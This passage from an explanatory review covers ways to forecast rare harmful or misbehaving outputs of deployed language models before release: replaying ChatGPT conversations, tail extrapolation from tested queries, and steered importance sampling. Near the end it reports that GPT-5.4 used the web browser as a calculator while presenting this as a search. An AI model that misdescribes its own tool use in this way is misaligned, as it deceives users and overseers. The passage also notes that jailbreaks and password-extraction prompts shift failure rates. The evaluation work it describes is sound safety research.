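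They interpolated between the five mixes and used the answers in the equation for group sizes. In the simulation, chi-square training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell slightly. Given the same arrivals, a group that keeps 85% of its members each round settles at twice the size of one that keeps 70%.

The satisfaction scores and stated intentions came from real people, but the researchers inferred from them how groups would shrink or recover. Observing this directly would have required a live experiment over many rounds, which was too expensive. The workers also didn't necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and saying yes in a survey is easier than continuing to use a product. Their comments suggested that they valued slang completions more than completions of common words, a preference the training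 loss didn't reflect.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later measured how changes in inputs after release affected a deployed model's behaviour, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each conversation in two sets of ChatGPT conversations, one from the time of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and one from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Since the same model answered both sets in the same test environment, any difference in its rate of misbehaviour came from the conversations. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the largest difference was a factor of about 2.5.

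If that was a rise, c was at least 2.5 for this model change. The comparison doesn't separate users' reactions to the new model from seasonal or other changes. It also doesn't show whether a badly served group left, because people who stopped using ChatGPT contribute no conversations.

### Forecasting failures that testing misses

A certificate from 900 random queries without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 300. A deployed model may receive billions of queries, and recent methods are meant to predict what will happen at that scale. They can make predictions at much larger scales than a certificate allows because they use more information from each query and rely on stronger assumptions.

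Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a query produces a harmful answer, even if no sampled answer is harmful. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that among the riskiest queries

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 6.6% (a score of −1) and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 19% (a score of −0.5). Each further tenfold drop in frequency adds another 0.5, so the forecast for one query in 100,000 is a score of 0.5, or a p of about 55%.

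The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

Both the forecast and a certificate assume that test and deployed queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in that distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks and other shifts can make catastrophic failures much more common. The forecast also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, while a certificate makes no such assumption about the shape of the tail, at least when losses have a known upper limit.

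The line can give a wrong forecast even when the users don't change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They scored the probability that an answer began with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. A forecast can be too low when a rare kind of prompt appears in deployment but not in the smaller test, because the line then describes only the common kinds.

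They also prove that two distributions' worst cases can differ by any amount at a large enough deployment size, however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance between the distributions. CVaR at a fixed α is more stable, since the earlier inequality shows that changing a share u of requests moves it by at most u/α. But the worst case among a billion queries corresponds to an α of one in a billion, where the bound is useful only if u is even smaller.

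Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the prompts were attempts to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Fine-tuning worked almost as well when the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt, but it then required samples of the harsher prompts that would appear in deployment.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate p for a single query. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and multiply each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method has its own support condition, since the altered model must be able to produce every answer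 that the original can. The researchers can ensure this because they choose the altered model and can blend in some of the original, but an operator can't choose what future users will send. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure.

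Replaying real conversations avoids assuming a tail shape, but it can't measure behaviour as rare as tail extrapolation can estimate. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, and the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute that error mainly to differences between the test environment and the live product, not to a change in what users asked. OpenAI also cautions that past conversations may not match the way people use a more capable model or a new tool. Requests that only a new tool makes possible are absent from the old data, so replaying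 more of it would not show how the model handles those requests.
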